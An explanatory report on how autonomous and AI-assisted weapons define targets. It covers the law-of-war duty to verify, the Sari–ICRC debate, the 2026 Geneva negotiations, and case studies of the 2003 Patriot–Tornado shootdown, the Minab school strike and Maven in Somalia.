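All of these methods depend on the sensor recording a difference. If a devil breaks the Felixer's beams exactly as a cat does, no analysis of the readings can show that the animal is new. A camera also records the devil's black coat and heavy head, so image recognition might be able to tell it from a cat. Rickards and colleagues recommended testing the camera model on devils. Until such a test shows that it does not target them, it is sensible to use an armed Felixer in Tasmania only on an island where no devils live.

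## What does the law of war require of a target definition?

Keeping Felixer traps away from houses protects pet cats fairly well because a pet does not become feral within seconds. In war, a person or vehicle can become a legitimate target, or stop being one, that quickly, often without any change that a sensor would register. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, still requires attackers to do what they can to verify that a target is legitimate.

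### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse full of shells may therefore be a military objective, but stop being one once the army has emptied it.

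The same rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those not aimed at a specific military objective. The ICRC gives the example of someone who activates an autonomous weapon against a type of troop carrier where they should expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The ICRC also considers an attack indiscriminate if the user does not know what else could trigger the weapon. That would apply to the commander in Moyes's example of the heat-seeking munition.

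Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. This resembles the threshold rule for sprayers, but the law doesn't specify how much military advantage justifies a given loss of civilian life. The harm and the advantage also depend on the particular target and the moment. Destroying a radar may open a route for an air raid today but achieve nothing next week, and the harm depends on who is near it at the time.

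The rules on precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians when circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Most of these duties require only what is "feasible", meaning practicable given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

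### The duty to verify a target

One precaution, the duty to verify targets, bears directly on target definitions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that its targets are military objectives, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything else under special protection. The duty also binds states that have not joined the protocol, such as Turkey, because it is part of customary law.

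This is a duty of effort, so hitting the wrong thing does not automatically break it. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the appeal judges asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available. The law therefore does not require a target definition that never fails, but attackers must use the means they have to check what they are attacking, which can include a different weapon. The ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may require a commander to use a weapon that lets a person look at the target before the strike, if doing so is feasible.

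### Why any sensor profile is a proxy

How well a sensor profile can stand in for lawful status depends on what makes the thing a target.

| What makes it a target | Example | What a sensor might register | What the sensor would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its nature | Warship | Hull shape, sound of the engines | Whether sinking it still brings an advantage |
| Its use | Hotel housing troops | A building | Who is staying there tonight |
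| Its purpose | Bridge the enemy is about to cross | A bridge | What the enemy intends |
| Its location | Hill | High ground | Whether anyone is fighting for it |
| A civilian's conduct | Person taking weapons from a base | A person carrying weapons | Why they are taking them |

Objects that are military by nature are the easiest to specify, because few civilian objects resemble them and their status seldom changes. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature, shape and course of a particular type of military submarine. But a pickup truck that soldiers have taken over looks the same as one full of fleeing civilians, and it is a military objective only while the soldiers are using it. Suppose a truck carries soldiers for two hours a day and its owner's vegetables the rest of the time. If a weapon always recognises the truck but detects it at a random time of day, there is a one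 in twelve chance that the truck is a legitimate target at that moment.

Specifying which people are legitimate targets is even harder. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. According to the ICRC, a civilian who steals rifles from a base loses protection if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell the rifles. The thief's movements could be exactly the same in both cases. When in doubt, an attacker bound by the protocol must presume that a person is a civilian.

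A combatant who surrenders or is left defenceless by wounds also becomes protected. No single gesture means surrender. France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may resemble one about to shoulder it and fire, at least in a sensor's simplified record. A wounded soldier might lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards enemy lines for help.

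Even a profile for tanks is a proxy for a lawful target, since a tank whose crew has just raised a white flag still has the shape of a tank. But it is a much closer proxy than a profile for "enemy fighter", and someone watching the battlefield may be able to stop the attack.

### Sari's argument about verification

When people use a weapon that finds its own targets, it is not obvious when they must finish verifying those targets. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that they cannot finish before they activate the weapon. He gives a shorter version of the argument in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

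1. Verification consists of four tasks. Attackers gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable that information is, characterise the target in law, and confirm that the thing they are about to strike is the thing they characterised. Sari calls the last task individuation.
2. The duty concerns a specific person or object. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not tell anyone whether the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.
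3. If people choose the target themselves, they can finish all four tasks before they launch the weapon.
4. If the weapon chooses its own target, there is no specific target yet when people activate it. They can classify a category of targets, write a profile and set the confidence a match must reach, but they can't confirm an individual target.
5. The duty therefore continues after activation, and the weapon has to carry out the part that remains.

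The argument depends mostly on the second step. Sari supports it with the wording of the treaty, which refers to the objectives an attacker is going to attack, and with draft rules of 1958, which required attackers both to have "duly identified" an objective and to have placed it in a recognised military category. National manuals also support it. Norway's requires attackers to locate the right person in a planned attack, and the American manual calls for them to confirm that the object of attack is the intended target.

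Sari uses two existing weapons to show how people and machines might divide the work. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target. Its users need not know where any target is. It searches for radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of signals from hostile air-defence systems. If it confirms a match, it dives on the radar, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting.

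The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by Rafael, has a mode that recognises targets from images. The system learns the characteristics of certain types of target before the strike, then compares them with images from its seeker in flight. The user decides in advance what it may do about secondary targets. In Sari's view, the machine does more of the work here, because it uses visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones and must track the target from detection to impact.

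| Verification task | Target chosen by a person | Harpy | SPICE-250 in recognition mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | People | Weapon, from radar signals | Weapon, from images |
| Assess reliability | People | Weapon, against its signal library | Weapon, against learned features |
| Characterise in law | People | People, for hostile radars as a category | People, for each type of target |
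| Confirm the individual target | People | Weapon | Weapon |

People also set the decision threshold, which is the level of confidence a match must reach. An officer who lowers it makes the weapon's verification of each target less strict, even though the legal definition of the category stays the same.

The argument also applies to duties other than verification. Nobody can finish weighing civilian harm against military advantage, or choose the least dangerous of several targets, without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it. Sari gives planners three ways to meet these duties after activation. The weapon can return control to a person, which slows it down and defeats much of its purpose. It can make the assessment itself, although experts widely agree that current systems cannot make the judgments that proportionality requires. Or its designers can program it to disengage whenever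 a strike would require a judgment it can't make.

The third option is a form of abstention. It requires the least of the technology but makes the weapon much less useful militarily. The weapon would have to recognise an empty barn and spare a radar parked beside it, because damage to a civilian building also calls for a proportionality assessment.

### The ICRC's case for deciding before activation

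The ICRC holds that the law binds people, who must themselves determine whether their attacks are lawful. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people cannot delegate the legal determination to them. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without human intervention, so activation is the last point at which a person can make that determination.

The user must therefore assess every strike the weapon might make, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time during the operation. The assessment must include reasonably foreseeable changes, such as a shift ending at a factory beside the road. On this view, each strike is an attack that begins at activation. The ICRC cites as a precedent a 1996 landmine treaty, under which several rules of this kind apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

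Proportionality is harder to assess for a weapon that can strike several times. According to the ICRC, the user may consider the strikes together if they are part of one limited attack, as when a group of loitering munitions destroys radars to disable an air-defence system. Otherwise, each strike must offer a sufficient military advantage of its own.

A person can make all these assessments in advance only if few things can happen. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to prohibit two kinds of weapon altogether, those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. It would restrict the rest in several ways:

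- **Targets.** The weapon may strike only objects that are military by nature.
- **Time, area and scale.** Users must limit how long it runs, how far it ranges and how many times it strikes.
- **Surroundings.** Users may activate it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision.** A person must be able to supervise it and switch it off in time, as far as this is feasible. Otherwise it needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

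Limits on time and area can greatly reduce the chance that a weapon encounters civilian vehicles that fit its target profile, even if its software stays the same. Suppose such vehicles enter the weapon's area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one arrives is about 10% if the weapon runs for an hour and 91% if it runs for a day. If the area were four times as large, with four times as many of these vehicles entering it, the one-hour chance would rise to 33%.

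These limits largely follow existing practice. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships use against incoming missiles, has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Sari agrees that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles, aircraft and other objects that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places.

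### Objections and replies

In the Lieber Institute post, Sari's first objection to the ICRC's position is that nobody can cleanly separate technical tasks from legal determinations. A weapon that collects readings and matches them to a profile is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and the treaty makes both part of verification. A defender of the ICRC could reply that the weapon determines only a fact, whether a signal matches the library, and that a person has already made the legal judgment that anything matching it, in this area and during this period, will be a military objective. This reply works when the profile is narrow and the surroundings are simple. But in a town where an army and a bus company use the same vehicles, a match would not establish that a vehicle is a military objective.

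The second objection is that a user cannot verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. Sari's argument is the stronger one here, because checking whether a particular signal comes from a hostile radar is hard to describe as anything but target verification, and it happens after launch. But the ICRC's practical concern still holds, because if a machine makes the final check, someone must judge beforehand whether that check will be good enough for everything the machine may encounter.

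Sari also finds the ICRC inconsistent. The ICRC holds that attackers should keep collecting information during an attack, and it warns against classifying objects as military objectives in advance. If the attack begins at activation, Sari says, a weapon that selects its own targets must itself collect and evaluate information after that point. The ICRC's warning partly answers this, because it makes an exception, "to some extent", for objects that are military by nature, the only targets the ICRC would allow such weapons to have. Sari's post does not mention the exception. A supervisor who watches the area and can stop the weapon could also collect and evaluate some of the information. A supervisor can't do this for a weapon that is out of contact, which the ICRC would allow if the weapon can reliably disable itself.

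His last objection is that the ICRC's premise would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because people must make every legal determination before activation and nobody can confirm the individual target until afterwards. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC recommends restricting most such weapons rather than banning them all. It can avoid the conclusion by treating the final match as a factual check, as in the reply to the first objection, but it would then have to accept that machines perform part of the duty to verify.

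The two positions are closer in practice than they appear. Both could permit a weapon like the Harpy to attack military radars, and in both of Sari's examples people decide the legal status of the target category. They differ on what machines may do as the technology improves. Sari thinks commanders may hand a verification task to a machine once they can anticipate how it will perform the task and can account for the result afterwards, so machines could later take over tasks that belong to operators today. Under the ICRC's limits, a better classifier would not make a borrowed truck or a person an acceptable target.

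### Proposals to regulate the profile itself

Lawmakers can also regulate what a machine's target profile describes. Article 36, which published Moyes's paper, proposes banning profiles that represent people or that users cannot adequately understand.

The first prohibition would apply whether a weapon detected people by body heat, shape, movement or weight. It would remove the need for the hardest judgments, about surrender, wounds and participation, without anyone having to show that a given classifier makes too many mistakes. It would not protect people inside or beside a vehicle that the weapon attacks, so users would still need to consider proportionality. The 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines lawful is a precedent. However, a device built for vehicles may also react to a person, as the pressure-plate figures showed, so a ban based only on the designer's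 intention would leave a gap, which the ICRC's wording, "designed or used", partly closes.

The second prohibition depends on what counts as understanding. A user can fully understand a landmine's weight threshold, and the mine will still kill a farmer who steps on it, so understanding is necessary but not enough. With image recognition, a user may know from extensive trials which vehicles a weapon attacks and which it ignores, yet be unable to say which visual features it relies on. The prohibition could exclude most machine learning if it requires users to identify those features, but it would exclude far less if they only need reliable knowledge of what triggers the weapon. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons that continue learning after activation, because their target profile may change after the user has assessed it.

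States have written technical conditions of this kind before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts from its ban weapons that scatter smaller explosives if, among other conditions, each weapon contains fewer than ten of these explosives, and each explosive can detect and engage "a single target object" and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. A 1907 treaty required some naval contact mines to become harmless once their users had lost control of them.

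### Do critics set a higher standard than the law does?

Opponents of new rules argue that critics hold these weapons to a standard that no other weapon has to meet. The duty to verify requires only what is feasible, and courts ask whether the attacker's belief was reasonable. Sari, who does not oppose regulation, points out that Article 57(2)(a)(i) does not require a human to perform each step. Soldiers also misread gestures, especially when they are tired or frightened.

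The lawful use of artillery strengthens this argument. A shell cannot recognise surrender, and a gunner several kilometres away may not see it either. Additional Protocol I protects a person whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. If nobody could have recognised the surrender, the attacker has not necessarily broken the rule.

But the gunner has at least judged that there is a military objective at a particular place and time. A weapon that searches for human shapes could single out one surrendering soldier after another, because each still fits the profile. The ICRC argues that using such weapons in swarms or at scale could, depending on the circumstances, amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law prohibits. That is a good reason to treat weapons that search for human shapes differently from artillery,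 although it applies much less to a weapon aimed at radars.

Governments have made a broader version of the argument. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey's representative said that references to human judgment and control in the text under negotiation created no legal standard beyond existing law and should not require constant, direct human control at every stage. Russia told a later meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and that these weapons could reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript.

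These objections are stronger against claims about existing law than against proposals for a treaty. The ICRC says that current law implies many of the limits it proposes, and opponents can reasonably dispute this, particularly the claim that every legal determination must come before activation. But states may agree to stricter rules if they consider the risk too high. They banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle.

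### What the Geneva text says

A Group of Governmental Experts began drafting elements of a possible agreement in Geneva in 2024. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report does not create binding rules, and its elements leave open whether any future agreement would be a treaty.

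The group settled on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death, without intervention by its human operator. An earlier draft dropped "identify" in May 2025, and the group restored it that December. Sari had urged the group to drop it again because people and machines share both identification and selection.

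According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair put on record the group's understanding that a weapon remains within the definition if people choose a category of targets and the system determines which members to attack. He distinguished this from a specific group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. "Enemy tanks in this valley" would be a category, while "the four tanks we photographed at the ford" would be a specific group. Moyes drew the same boundary between a "what" and a "where and when", but the Chair's version also covers targets that may have moved.

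The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It also no longer requires the parts to be "functionally integrated", as the June 2026 draft did. Article 36 had warned against wording that might cover only weapons with all their functions in one unit. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari objects that under the looser wording, states might have to legally review every sensor in a network where any of several may supply the data for a strike, because it may not be clear in advance which of them belong to the weapon.

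The June draft called for the critical functions of these weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to a United Nations transcript, a revision presented at the final session removed "adequate" as ambiguous and added that the weapon's effects must be predictable as well as its operation. Neither version specifies an error rate or how to measure one.

The drafts called for a level of human judgment and control appropriate to the context. At the final session the phrase became "control and human judgment". Greece accepted the change but preferred the earlier wording, according to a United Nations transcript. The June draft also asked states to operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, with "assessment of legal obligations by a human". According to Sari, this last phrase could mean that a person must answer for the assessment, or that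 a person must carry out every part of it, as the ICRC holds. He urged the group to adopt the first meaning.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, shows how far the group had provisionally moved towards the ICRC's limits on target definitions.

| Subject | ICRC's proposal | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People as targets | Prohibit | No separate ban, but states should restrict use to "military objects" |
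| Objects as targets | Only those that are military by nature | States should limit the types of target |
| Unpredictable effects | Prohibit | Prohibit use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires |
| Time, area and number of strikes | Limit all three | States should limit or otherwise restrict the scale, including all three |
| Civilians nearby | Use only where there are none | States should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter to reduce the likelihood of harm |
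| Changes after activation | Prohibit if they make the weapon unpredictable | States should prevent significant changes to mission parameters without human intervention |

The draft was not the final version, and most of its limits use "should". After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria still considered the remaining text a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

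### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the group's work. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee suggested a slower timetable, with 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end.

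The conference agreed to less than either proposal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members extended the discussions for two years to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it favorably or unfavorably. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

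Because the members decide by consensus, any one of them could also block a treaty in 2028. Supporters could instead agree one outside the convention, as most countries did when they banned anti-personnel mines completely in 1997, after the convention had only restricted them the year before. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026, so supporters may have the numbers to do this again. But Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and a treaty would not bind countries that refused to join it.

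## How have military target definitions failed in use?

The definition agreed in Geneva covers weapons that can engage a target without a human operator's intervention, so it leaves out software that only proposes targets for a person to approve. But people sometimes approve mistaken targets. In 2003 an American missile crew shot down a British aircraft that their computer had classified as an enemy missile. In 2026 missiles struck an Iranian school that, according to officials, military software had recommended as a target.

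Such mistakes can begin in at least four ways, each with a different remedy. Suppose an army wants to strike enemy barracks.

| Failure | How it could happen | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Overbroad profile | The software marks every long, low building with trucks outside, including schools | Narrower criteria |
| Stale data | The record once described a barracks correctly, but the building has become a school | Newer data |
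| Lost status | A current image shows the right barracks, but the soldiers inside have just surrendered | Someone who can watch until impact and call off the strike |
| Unchecked approval | An officer approves the proposed target without consulting any other source | An independent check |

One strike can involve several of these failures. A target's loss of status is the hardest to prove afterwards, because the attackers' images will still show the building they meant to hit.

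### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the air force's inquiry, which drew on the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

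The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The Patriot's computer had classified the object from its flight path and other features, including its failure to answer IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a working transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The criteria for that class were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The object was a Tornado, a friendly aircraft, which met the criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

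A broad profile protects the crew from unexpected missiles. But this battery was fighting one particular enemy, and nobody had narrowed the profile to that enemy's missiles.

The lack of an IFF reply was also a poor sign of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado's transponder had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The air force had procedures for flying home without IFF, but the Tornado's crew did not know they needed them. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered that query either.

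### What the Patriot crew could have checked

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused their training on identifying false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

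The crew fired after the identification friend or foe (IFF) query had gone unanswered. A faulty transponder had misled both the crew and the computer. The missing answer was already one of the computer's criteria, so it gave the crew no independent evidence.

Other units might have known that the aircraft was friendly, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a working transponder if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

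In this case, the target profile was too broad and the crew approved the engagement without checking the target, though they had little to check it against and followed their rules of engagement. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

### Two aircraft among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriots in the same war engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the ballistic missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriots also fired at two coalition aircraft, killing three people in all. The flight data of the second aircraft, which the American think tank CNAS (2017) identifies as a Navy F-18, met the system's criteria for a ballistic missile.

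The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two out of eleven. Precision was therefore about 82%, even though the Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 friendly flights. All nine enemy missiles were ballistic, and neither the British nor the American report mentions Iraq firing an anti-radiation missile. The anti-radiation missile profile, which the Tornado matched, may therefore have had no true targets in this war.

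A simple model shows how the causes combine:

wrong engagements = *N* × *s* × *m* × *a*.

Here *N* is the number of friendly flights, *s* the share that do not answer IFF, *m* the share of those silent flights that match the profile, and *a* the share of matches at which a crew fires. With 41,000 flights and invented values of 1% for *s*, 0.5% for *m* and 100% for *a*, the expected number of wrong engagements is about two. Cutting any one of the three shares by 90% would reduce this to about 0.2. Better transponders, a narrower profile or a useful check for the crew could each have prevented most of the expected errors.

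The Defense Science Board found that encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic. Such a protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but this war had more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The board recommended giving operators more control. The crew that shot down the Tornado already had to decide whether to fire, so more control would have helped them only if they also had better information and training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which acknowledged that the Army had trained Patriot officers for 12 years to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything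 else in the air had "atrophied".

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

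Public evidence showed that the site was a school. In commercial satellite images, it appears to have been walled off from an adjacent military base, with separate entrances, by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump blamed Iran in March and later said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. But O'Connor notes that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Torpey reports that the mission concluded the attackers had failed in their duty to verify the target and had acted recklessly,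 knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

How the school became a target is much less certain. The fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. According to Torpey's summary of their account, American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff fed the site into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps to prepare targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes.

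The officials also said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Torpey reports that Palantir told Bloomberg it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Two people who know its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. If the officials and Palantir are both right, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

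The Pentagon has released none of its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike but the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months, but O'Connor found that it was still unreleased on 26 November. Outsiders therefore can't check how much Maven contributed or who else reviewed the target.

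### What kind of failure was Minab?

According to officials, the site already had its military label when staff entered it into Maven. There is no public evidence that a classifier mistook an image of the school for a military building. A more accurate image classifier would have made a difference only if someone had used it to check the record against recent images.

The best-supported explanation is outdated data. "Revolutionary Guard facility" may be a sound target category, and the label may once have been correct for this site, but it was about nine years out of date. The label may still have been correct for the base next door, in which case the error was in the recorded boundary.

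The school had also lost whatever military status the site once had, but newer data would have revealed this change, so better record-keeping could have saved it. Better records would do much less for soldiers inside a barracks who have decided to surrender, because even an image taken a minute before impact may not show their decision.

It is plausible that nobody checked the target before approving it, but this is less certain. The officials said that nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site before the missiles were launched, but other staff may have.

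These categories do not cover every bad input. Torpey also describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot generated a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Updating the information would not have helped, because it had never been true, but checking it against an independent source could have.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether targeting software makes mistakes more or less common. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, looked for a pattern in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines the period around December 2017, when the US military introduced Project Maven there, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson. This early version used computer vision to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage.

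The study compares strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Deaths per strike are calculated from the numbers in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
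| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in that rate.

The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but this rise could be due to chance. If the strikes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

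The rules for strikes in Somalia also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of the country as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The looser rules would have applied for about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived, and apparently for all 24 months after. Lower-ranking commanders could also now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

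The Intercept published the same study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The headline has the sequence right, but the data can't show that Maven caused the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Bot Mutiny quotes the article as admitting that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". The study also had no comparison area where the rules changed but Maven was absent. Starting the comparison in March 2017 would exclude the main rule change but leave only nine months of strikes before Maven.

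The study is more useful against the claim that Maven has already been shown to protect civilians, because Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced harm. Maven's advocates would also have to count the additional strikes that faster targeting makes possible. With 153 strikes instead of 64, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep total deaths at 25.

Early Maven software was also unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%, in new terrain under uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

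Even a correct detection can lead to a disputed strike. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Shabibi reports that a survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was treating the people inside as enemies. The published account does not include what else the commander knew.

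### Errors without a machine

People also make such errors without targeting software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) describes one he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight, and intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

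Ramos had several sources that all agreed, so a rule requiring a second opinion might not have helped. The sources may not have been independent. Soldiers who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to see one, and two teams looking at the same distant figures can make the same mistake. The Patriot crew had a similar problem because the computer and the IFF query both depended on one transponder.

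Ramos concludes that people should still make lethal decisions in close combat, because they can infer intent from context and behaviour in ways that software cannot. His own case shows how badly that judgment can go wrong under stress, though he uses it to argue for humility about war in general. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, and says sensors can tell things apart in the sky in a straightforward way. The Tornado, however, was shot down while following the published height and speed procedures for returning to its base.

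### Could targeting software reduce harm?

Ramos concedes that software which combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in Khowst. The argument for such software is stronger in Minab, where the analyst's notes, the satellite images and the online map all contradicted the database. Computers can quickly compare thousands of records with other sources. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Torpey reports that a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the features had already caught some anomalies, but Palantir has an interest in that claim and has published no figures.

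Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. Software that merely copies existing military tasks can repeat this error faster. He said that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. On this view, the benefit depends on what the buyer asks the software to do, since the same data could be used to find more targets or to look for reasons to reject them.

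Automation can also save lives directly, since a system slower than the Patriot might have let through some of the nine ballistic missiles. But the Patriot was defending against fast objects that are military by nature, so we can infer little from this benefit about software that proposes buildings or people as targets.

### How readily people approve what the machine proposes

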